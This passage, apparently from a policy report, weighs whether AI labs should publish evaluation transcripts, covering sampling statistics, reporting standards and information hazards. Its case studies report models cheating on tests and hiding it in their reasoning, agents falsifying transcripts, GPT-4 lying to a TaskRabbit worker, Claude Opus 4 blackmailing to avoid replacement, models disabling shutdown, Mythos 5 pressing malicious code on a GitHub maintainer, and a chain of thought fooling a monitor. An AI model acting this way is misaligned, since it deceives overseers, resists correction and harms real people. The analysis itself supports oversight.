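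Finally, scores don't measure harm an agent does along the way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details while failing. Some of their agents booked flights with the wrong card. In the τ-Bench runs, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when customers pushed for refunds or upgrades that were against the rules.

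Agents can also act against real people, as they did in AISI's test in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team investigated after noticing unusual data transfers. The investigation found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, but a table of scores would not have included them.

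### How many runs outsiders need to read

A single transcript can prove that something happened. To show that it rarely happens, outsiders need many runs, and chance has to pick them.

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs, the probability that n randomly chosen runs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Readers who find no case in n such runs can calculate a 95% upper bound on p, which is the rate at which they would have had a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

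| Random runs read, with no case found | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a lab publishes only three runs that it picked, outsiders can't put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, because it could be present in every run the lab left out.

Readers can use the rates that evaluators have measured to estimate how many transcripts they need to read. If a model tries to cheat in 7.8% of runs, 37 random transcripts give readers a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. They would need about 1,000 to have the same chance of seeing successful cheating at the Cybench rate of 0.3%. CAISI is therefore right to warn that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. A small sample can still be informative about common behaviour. METR sampled 30 random agents from the OpenAI incident and found that 9 had received work that originated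 with one coordinating agent. That puts the true share between about 15% and 49%, which is imprecise but enough to establish that the coordinator mattered.

Outsiders need to read fewer transcripts when a test has fewer runs. If they read a random 100 of OpenAI's 205 ExploitBench runs and didn't find the behaviour they were looking for, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in at most four of the 205.

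The calculation depends on a few conditions that a lab could easily break by accident. Individual runs have to be picked at random, because cheating often clusters in particular tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so 300 runs of 30 tasks would be much less informative than 300 runs drawn from the whole test. The lab also has to say how many runs there were, including any it discarded. Ideally, it would publish a numbered list of runs and let an outsider draw the numbers.

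Withholding even a few runs can greatly raise the upper bound that readers can put on how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose the lab draws 300 runs and withholds 15 as too sensitive. Even if the other 285 are clean, a suspicious reader has to treat all 15 as possible cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to between 7% and 8%. Masking passages within the 15 would be much better than removing them, as long as readers could still recognise the behaviour.

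One proposal that takes these drawbacks into account is for labs to share their tests privately with governments, other labs and outside evaluators, and to publish only a small, roughly random subset with transcripts. CAISI similarly suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks, so that the tester can keep the rest secret for future models. Thirty random runs would be a good start. They would almost certainly have exposed B4's refusals, and one person could read them in about a week. But they are too few to show that something is rare, and "roughly random" leaves room for a lab to swap out a few embarrassing runs, which would destroy the sample's statistical value.

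For harmless tests, it's realistic to publish everything. Kapoor and colleagues released the records of all 21,730 runs in their project, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 to run. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but none tests hacking. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, encrypts the files to keep automated scrapers from adding the answers to later models' training data. This is an easy way to prevent contamination, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, because anyone can download the script that decrypts the files.

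### Detailed reports as an alternative

A lab that doesn't want to publish transcripts can write a much better report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a lab states:

- which threat the test is relevant to, with an example question and answer
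- how many questions there are, and how the lab wrote and graded them
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, prompts and tools
- how many runs it did and how uncertain the scores are
- how human experts performed, or why a comparison with them wouldn't make sense
- what it concluded, and which results would have changed its mind.

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

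Labs were some way from meeting this standard when it came out. Reed and his co-authors applied it to three reports from spring 2025, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing the prompts and tools in full, and saying what would prove the conclusion wrong. Most of these gaps would be easy to fix, and one example question reveals little about a private test.

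Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that labs should publish results both with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards indicates how much harm someone could do after getting around them, and the result with safeguards indicates how well the safeguards work. Decisions about release and further development need both. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a lab may be able to offer it through a monitored service, but should not let people download it, because they could strip out the safeguards. If a model has no dangerous abilities but refuses nothing, it may be safe to release, though the lab needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger one.

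Reports like these can replace transcripts for many purposes. In a multiple-choice biology test, the transcript contains little beyond the question, the reasoning and the answer, and a good report can cover the refusals, the number of attempts and the comparison with experts. It can also include information that no transcript contains, such as which results would lead the lab to classify a model as high-risk. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and saw transcripts from similar tests of another model, but it couldn't learn these thresholds because OpenAI kept them private.

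A report can't reveal a problem that its authors haven't noticed. A STREAM-style report on τ-Bench Airline could have correctly given the number of tasks, the grading method, the model versions and the margins of error, even though half of the tasks were broken. STREAM also covers quality control, but a lab can describe its checks accurately and still have missed something. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates the reporting and not the test, and that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate the results.

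Transcripts are most valuable for long agent runs, where a model has thousands of chances to do something nobody planned for. They add least to question-and-answer tests in biology, where the questions and answers are also among the hardest material to publish safely. The first version of the STREAM checklist covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking. That is true of most of the checklist, but an extended version should probably also ask for some randomly chosen transcripts.

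### What transcripts leave out

Even a complete transcript may not explain why a model did something. When AISI's staff looked at runs with cheating, they often found no mention of it in the chain of thought. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Readers should therefore rely mainly on the recorded actions, and shouldn't assume a model didn't cheat because its reasoning doesn't mention cheating.

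The set of transcripts can also be incomplete, as METR's first batch from OpenAI was. Readers of a sample can't learn anything about runs that were left out of the set it came from. Transcripts also aren't always reliable, since METR found that agents had partly falsified some of the 2026 transcripts it reviewed.

Outsiders will also have to use AI models to read most of what a lab publishes, and those models make mistakes. CAISI found that its AI reviewers wrongly flagged many legitimate solutions to capture-the-flag tasks until it gave them each task's intended solution. It also combined the verdicts of several models, which reduced the effect of any one model's occasional errors. Transcripts would be much easier to check if labs also supplied the intended solutions. CAISI suggests sharing the solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data.

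## How a published transcript could help attackers

The details that let outsiders check a run, such as the exact commands and the model's reasons for giving up on a plan, may also help someone repeat the attack. This is an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, and models often make mistakes in these tests, so a transcript full of bad advice may do an attacker more harm than good.

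Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because a capable reader can work them out. One of his examples is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent option, even a publicly available one, because this saves an attacker from searching through a huge number of possibilities. Bostrom also describes a template hazard, in which people copy a way of working that nobody has written down as instructions.

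A transcript can contain all four. Software can detect and mask much of the data, but a lab may have to remove the finding itself to remove an idea.

### What a transcript can give away

The most obvious danger is that a transcript reveals a flaw in real software that its maker has not yet fixed. For this reason, OpenAI withheld the methods GPT-6 Astra used to break into commercial products. Attackers look for such information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used its models, describes an extortionist who appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions (reports that outsiders send a company about its security flaws in return for a reward) during attacks on specific targets.

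A description of a flaw helps readers who can write the attack themselves, while working attack code also helps those who can't. Models are making it easier for the second group to write attacks, so masking the code probably protects less than it did a couple of years ago.

Transcripts can also include live passwords and access keys, or identify a company that the model broke into. One operator in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically scanned them for passwords and keys. A similar scan might well find a password that a redactor missed in a long transcript. But this is the easiest material to deal with, since reviewers rarely need the password to see what the model did with it, and the company can change it before the lab publishes anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive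 information that isn't central to a test's results, which would generally cover passwords.

Techniques for getting more out of a model are harder to handle than passwords, because reviewers need to see the prompt and the tools to judge whether a different set-up would have raised the score. A transcript may show which instructions stopped the model from refusing, which tools helped it most, and how it divided a long job among subordinate agents. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more of them could be sensitive to share. Rivals may also want to train on these parts of a transcript, which Bostrom would call an intellectual property hazard.

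Finally, a transcript can draw attention to an idea. This risk applies even to collections of already public material. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, prints only short excerpts and no new attack code, but concedes that a shared record can make exploit research easier to find. Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a lab blacks out one step of a transcript, readers can see which step to work on. The lab can reduce this effect by also masking some harmless steps of the same kind.

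### ARC Evals and Auto-GPT

Labs and evaluators faced this choice well before 2026. In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents ran on scaffolding, software that connects a language model to tools and lets it take many steps in a row. Humans supervised every run. When one task called for a phishing attack, the experimenters played the victim.

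Before publication, ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of runs with its own scaffolding, along with its more detailed accounts of what those agents did well and badly. It explained that such research might make dangerous agents easier to build. For example, Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told ARC Evals that he had been inspired by the description of its earlier tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. Auto-GPT was an open-source program that let a language model pursue a goal by setting itself one task after another.

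A summary in a system card gave Richards the idea of running a language model as an agent, and that was enough for him to write his own software without a transcript. In Bostrom's terms, this was an idea hazard. Removing the 2023 transcripts could protect ARC Evals' prompts and methods, but to prevent another Auto-GPT, a lab would have had to withhold the summary too. That would have deprived the public of the warning that such agents were possible.

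ARC Evals thought that a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway, partly because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models, had started independently and before ARC Evals published its work. This is fairly good evidence that others were working on similar ideas. But an evaluator has an obvious interest in believing that its own publications made little difference, and even if ARC Evals was right, the system card may have brought Auto-GPT forward by some weeks or months. That would have done harm only if somebody could have used the extra time to prepare, or if the agents had been dangerous in the meantime. ARC Evals' tests strongly indicated that the agents of 2023 could not even evade the people supervising them, so the harm was probably small.

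ARC Evals redacted some material even though its best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk overall and done relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so ARC Evals chose to err on the side of caution for the time being. It invited safety researchers to ask for the unpublished material, planned to share some of it with labs and policymakers, and said it might publish it later.

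Withholding the transcripts was sensible in 2023, because ARC Evals could publish them later but could not take them back once they were out. The argument for continuing to withhold them is much weaker now. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, anyone can download frameworks for running hacking agents, such as PentAGI. Attackers can probably find better scaffolding than ARC Evals' freely available.

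### A test for added risk

ARC Evals was asking what would have happened if nobody had published the description. A lab can ask the same question about any transcript in four parts.

1. How much does the transcript give an attacker beyond what is already public?
2. How many people or groups could use it?
3. How long will the advantage last?
4. Can defenders act on the information, and how much of the danger would that remove?

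The table applies these questions to transcripts about an old software flaw that the maker has fixed, a flaw with no fix yet, and a laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Old, fixed flaw | Unfixed flaw | Biology protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacker's work that the transcript saves | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| Groups able and willing to use it | 500 | 500 | 5 |
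| Months the advantage lasts | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Share of targets that stay exposed | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| Product of the four | 7.5 | 810 | 120 |

For the old flaw, published write-ups already cover most of what the transcript shows, and nearly all users have installed the fix. For the unfixed flaw, the table assumes that writing and installing a fix takes two months, and that a tenth of users protect themselves sooner, perhaps by turning off the affected feature. Few groups have the laboratory and training to use the biology protocol, but it stays useful for ten years and there is no fix to install.

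The product measures how much help attackers get, not how much damage they do with it. With these numbers, the biology protocol is the most harmful of the three if the same amount of help leads to more than about seven times as much harm as it would with the unfixed flaw. A pathogen that can spread between people could easily exceed that ratio.

If the lab holds the transcript about the unfixed flaw until users have installed the fix, the second column becomes similar to the first, and the product falls by about 99%. Software makers and researchers agree on disclosure deadlines for much the same reason. A two-month delay would barely reduce the risk from the biology protocol, which will be as useful to an attacker in two months as it is today.

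Labs are probably most likely to get the first question wrong, because they may not know everything that is public, and their staff can easily overrate material that was expensive to produce. Before publishing a hacking transcript, a lab could check by giving the same task to a freely available model without the transcript. If the model succeeds cheaply several times in a row, the transcript adds little. The lab would have to run this comparison in a sealed environment, and for biology it would need experts to judge the answers.

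### How long an advantage lasts in cybersecurity

Many hacking transcripts may become less sensitive within a year, as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, match today's best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared slightly older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

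Safeguards do little to preserve the gap. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. If a model first managed an attack in a test in April, an attacker with a downloaded model may be able to do similar work by November without seeing the transcript.

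Uren (2026) took this reasoning further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that the debate about restricting Anthropic's most capable hacking model no longer mattered. But delaying attackers by several months can still be valuable. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had models of similar ability. A lab that publishes a transcript on the day of the test shortens this delay.

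An open model that does well on average may also be unable to reproduce a specific result. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser, and it compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The same model failed against Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000 on computing. A transcript of a closed model's successful attack on a browser like Chrome could therefore be very useful to attackers whose own model can't find a way in.

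The testers' set-up may stay useful to attackers longer than the attack recorded in a transcript. In the Firefox experiment, each successful attack cost only about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including early tests and the work of building a realistic practice environment. An attacker who could copy a good set-up might avoid some of that expense and could then reuse it against the next version of the browser, while the attack stops working once users update. So a lab that releases a transcript after the fix might still have reason to mask parts of the set-up, even though that makes the run harder to repeat.

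The Firefox experiment also shows that a flaw can be exploited after its fix is published but before users receive it. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build attacks from security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model's fastest attack took 12 hours. Closed models had done similar work earlier in the year. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and complete attacks in 8 cases from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that code.

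A lab that waits for a fix before publishing a transcript should wait until most users have installed it, not just until the maker has written it. The extra wait may be short for a browser that updates itself every week. But industrial equipment can run old software for years, so the lab may have to mask the relevant steps permanently or accept that some machines will remain exposed.

### Why biology is different

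Open models are catching up in biology as well. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation. Someone could argue that biology transcripts will soon add little to what a downloaded model offers, like hacking transcripts.

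This argument is weaker for biology because defenders benefit less from extra time. The attack in an old hacking transcript stops working once users update their browsers, but people can't become immune to a pathogen as easily. Governments can develop vaccines, stockpile treatments and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but these measures take years, and none of them makes a published protocol useless. The risk from a wrongly released transcript may last a few months for hacking, but it might last decades for biology. This worry also came up throughout the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers.

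Hacking transcripts also give better evidence that a method works than biology transcripts do. When a model captures the flag in a hacking test, a reader knows that the steps worked, at least on that machine. A biology transcript usually contains advice that nobody has tried in a laboratory, and some of it will be wrong, like the factor-of-ten errors and guessed doses that Anthropic's experts found in Claude Mythos 5.1's answers. The typical biology transcript is therefore less useful to an attacker than it looks. The experts' detailed grading may be more dangerous to publish than the model's answers, because a reader who has both can tell which parts to trust and how to correct the rest.

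Attention hazards are more serious in biology too. In Bostrom's example, defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, and an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders are at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. A lab's choice of scenario therefore shows attackers which threats the lab takes seriously, even if every answer in the transcript is harmless. McCaslin and colleagues marked several items in their reporting standard as especially likely to create information or attention hazards, and warned that the unmarked items could also create them.

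Biology tests vary a lot in how much their transcripts could help an attacker. Many textbooks explain how to keep a common laboratory strain alive, so a lab can publish a few examples at that level with little risk. The case for withholding is strongest for long sessions in which an expert and a model without safeguards work through a whole plan. Each answer may be available somewhere, but finding the right ones and putting them in order is a large part of the work.

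### What defenders lose when a lab holds back

Much of the security profession complained that Anthropic disclosed too little in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a report about real attackers. It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps.

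Anthropic's 13-page report includes no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let a company check whether the same attackers have been in its systems. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont concluded that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but didn't name any. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted this with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which included indicators and also concerned a group with suspected links to China that used AI.

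Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This was much better than sharing nothing, and those firms can protect many of their own customers. But a small company without such an agreement couldn't search its own records for those indicators. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it couldn't be sure it had identified every victim.

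The added-risk test suggests that Anthropic should have published most of the indicators. A list of addresses barely helps other criminals break into anything. The original group can learn from it what investigators have noticed, which can be a good reason to delay publication during an investigation. But Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts, so the group knew that somebody had found it. Naming the tools would also have carried little risk, because they were freely available and, as Beaumont pointed out, defenders already had ways to detect these techniques.

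Some of the details critics wanted were riskier to publish than others. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points". The attackers had used the prompts to get a model with safeguards to take part in a break-in, and publishing them word for word might have helped other people do the same until Anthropic had adapted its defences. Code samples could be anything from harmless to directly reusable. Anthropic disclosed that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including login details that didn't work, but gave no rates for these failures. Publishing the rates would have helped defenders judge how much to fear such attacks, and would hardly have helped attackers, who could see the failures anyway.

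Anthropic's choice of what to include in its 2025 report is hard to justify on security grounds alone. It explained in general terms how the group had talked Claude into cooperating and how the group's software divided an attack into small tasks. Other attackers could imitate both, while defenders got few technical details they could search for. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the group's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The report may have contributed a little to that spread, as the GPT-4 system card did to Auto-GPT, but attackers would probably have adopted this approach without it, given the public frameworks now available.

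The 2026 report includes sections with indicators of compromise for several groups, so Anthropic seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism. Its account of a Russian espionage group also shows why such lists need to come out quickly. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until they no longer did. File fingerprints may be out of date within days against such a group. In 2025, Anthropic published its report on the Chinese group about two months after detecting the group, and many of the indicators might have been out of date by then even if Anthropic had printed them all. Information about how often the attackers' model failed, and at which steps, would have stayed useful for longer.

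## How transcripts are misread

A transcript that gives attackers nothing useful can still mislead people who read it in good faith. Journalists, researchers and labs have drawn wrong conclusions from transcripts and from short accounts of them. Most made one of four mistakes. They treated a chain of thought as a confession or as proof of what the model believed, quoted one line from a run of thousands of steps, forgot what the testers had told the model, or took a rare result for typical behaviour.

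### Why the mistakes are easy to make

A chain of thought resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers follow it as a story in which each thought leads to the next. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports one of the few experiments on how people read model reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg measured which earlier steps in a text influenced a later one, then asked people to pick the influential step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when most participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 42% of the time. People who read transcripts for a living may do better, but the result is a reason to doubt explanations of a model's action that rely on the sentence before it.

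Long runs also contain contradictory lines. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an AISI report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated hacking exercises in which models often wrote that the online services they reached were real and, elsewhere in the same transcript, that they were simulated. A writer could support either conclusion with an accurate quotation.

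A line late in a transcript may also rest on a guess the model made earlier. Models on long tasks run out of room for their history, so they periodically summarize it and continue from the summary. In one of AISI's runs, the summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. A reader who starts after such a summary sees the assumption that these were simulated, but not the reasoning that led to it.

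A tester's unclear instructions can make a model's harmless confusion look sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, lists ten alarming behaviours for which later investigation found a benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the instructions hadn't made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The models stopped disabling the mechanism once the researchers clarified this.

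### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, contains a widely retold excerpt from a test of the model. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

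A *Vice* headline said that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker by pretending to be a vision-impaired human. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story in his 2024 book *Nexus*. Many readers pictured a program that met an obstacle, thought of paying a human to remove it, and went online to find one.

ARC Evals, which had run the test, later released fuller notes. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher operated the browser for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the notes in June 2023 and pointed out that a human had also suggested using TaskRabbit, and that GPT-4 had received much more human prompting than OpenAI's account implied.

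GPT-4 did come up with the lie, which is still interesting, but the excerpt was poor evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme alone. The same section of the card reports that ARC Evals had found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously, a finding that spread much less widely than the anecdote. Two more sentences, on who had operated the browser and who had thought of TaskRabbit, would have prevented most of the confusion. Without them, sceptics couldn't judge what the model had done, even though the card had enough detail to get the developer of Auto-GPT started.

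### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a few lines about a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Even when it read that the new system was more capable and shared its values, it made the threat in 84% of runs.

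Anthropic disclosed the most important conditions. The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and the designers had left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic also said that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had them. Headlines left this out. TechCrunch wrote that the model turns to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", although the engineer, the affair and the replacement were all invented. The 84% figure made the misreading worse because it sounded like the rate at which the model blackmails people in general, when it was the rate in one version of a scenario built to produce blackmail.

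A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) with the experiments and the code. It covered 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment, so the behavior was not unique to Claude. In another test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested, so a headline based on only the first figure would have been very different from one based on only the second.

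Later researchers studied what leads models to blackmail in such scenarios. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to analyse what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed, yet those are the sentences a journalist would quote. A rate of 18% is still troubling, but "a model sometimes blackmails people in a contrived situation" is a much more accurate summary than "a model fights for its life". No one could have told from the original few lines which summary was more accurate.

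### How Anthropic misread its own transcripts

Anthropic had the complete transcripts of its 2026 incidents and still misread them. In July, it judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and the models wrote that they were in a simulation. Anthropic accepted that the models believed this and called the belief arguably reasonable.

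The July post already contained a reason to doubt its reading of the transcript. Early in the PyPI run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. By August 31, Anthropic was describing motivated reasoning as one of two alignment issues behind the incidents. On September 9, it withdrew the July reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

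The change was based partly on experiments. In some, Anthropic resampled the transcripts, restarting the model from points within them, often with edits. In another, it showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and out of context.

| What Anthropic did | How Claude Mythos 5 responded |
|---|---|
| Showed each tool output to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of outputs to come from real systems; in the run itself, the model had clearly done so for 1% |
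| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of restarts instead of 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so |
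| Reminded the model which systems were in scope | It stopped at once in 90% of restarts if the reminder came last, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |

The 79% and 1% figures are not fully comparable. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the model in the run did not address the question in 27% of its actions. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, and some of the gap may be a sensible response to that statement. But even in the actions where the model did address the question, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. The second row is harder to explain in these ways, because the model acknowledged the danger and continued at the same rate.

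Anthropic also notes that its edits and simulated replies could not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that each restart inherited any harmful behaviour already in the transcript. AI models graded most of the outputs, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual rates. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The model was writing an argument for continuing when one tool produced the phrase "building a justification for continuing", so this damning-sounding result may simply describe the text.

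Another finding from September illustrates a common mistake. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by an unreleased research model that recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three incidents, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the encouraging result had largely been luck.

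Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real company, which a reader could easily take as an admission that it knew it was doing wrong. But when Anthropic paused the run and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was mainly mistaken about whether it had permission. It was still at fault, since it hardly ever checked, but this mistake suggests a different remedy than knowingly acting without permission would.

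Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run because the chain of thought convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Human readers could likewise go through the actions once before reading the model's explanations.

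### The messages to a GitHub maintainer

AISI's test in July produced very quotable material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Constantin reports that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution. That made the task harder, but AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed.

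The August headlines included TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) and Moon's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), on Engadget. "Rogue" suggests a model with aims of its own, whereas AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish its assigned task, with internet access AISI had granted. "Spree" makes the two companies' models sound equally responsible, though OpenAI's accounted for two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, both in one run.

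In October, some coverage confused the July incident with the experiments that followed it. The full headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) says that the model continued even when tests flagged the risk to real people. Constantin's article opens with the model attacking a project belonging to real people even after being told that its targets were real. AISI gave the model no such warning during the incident. The finding that it continued after a warning comes from the later replays, in which a simulator generated every response and nobody could be hurt.

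For these replays, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. Once the summary contained about four of them, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

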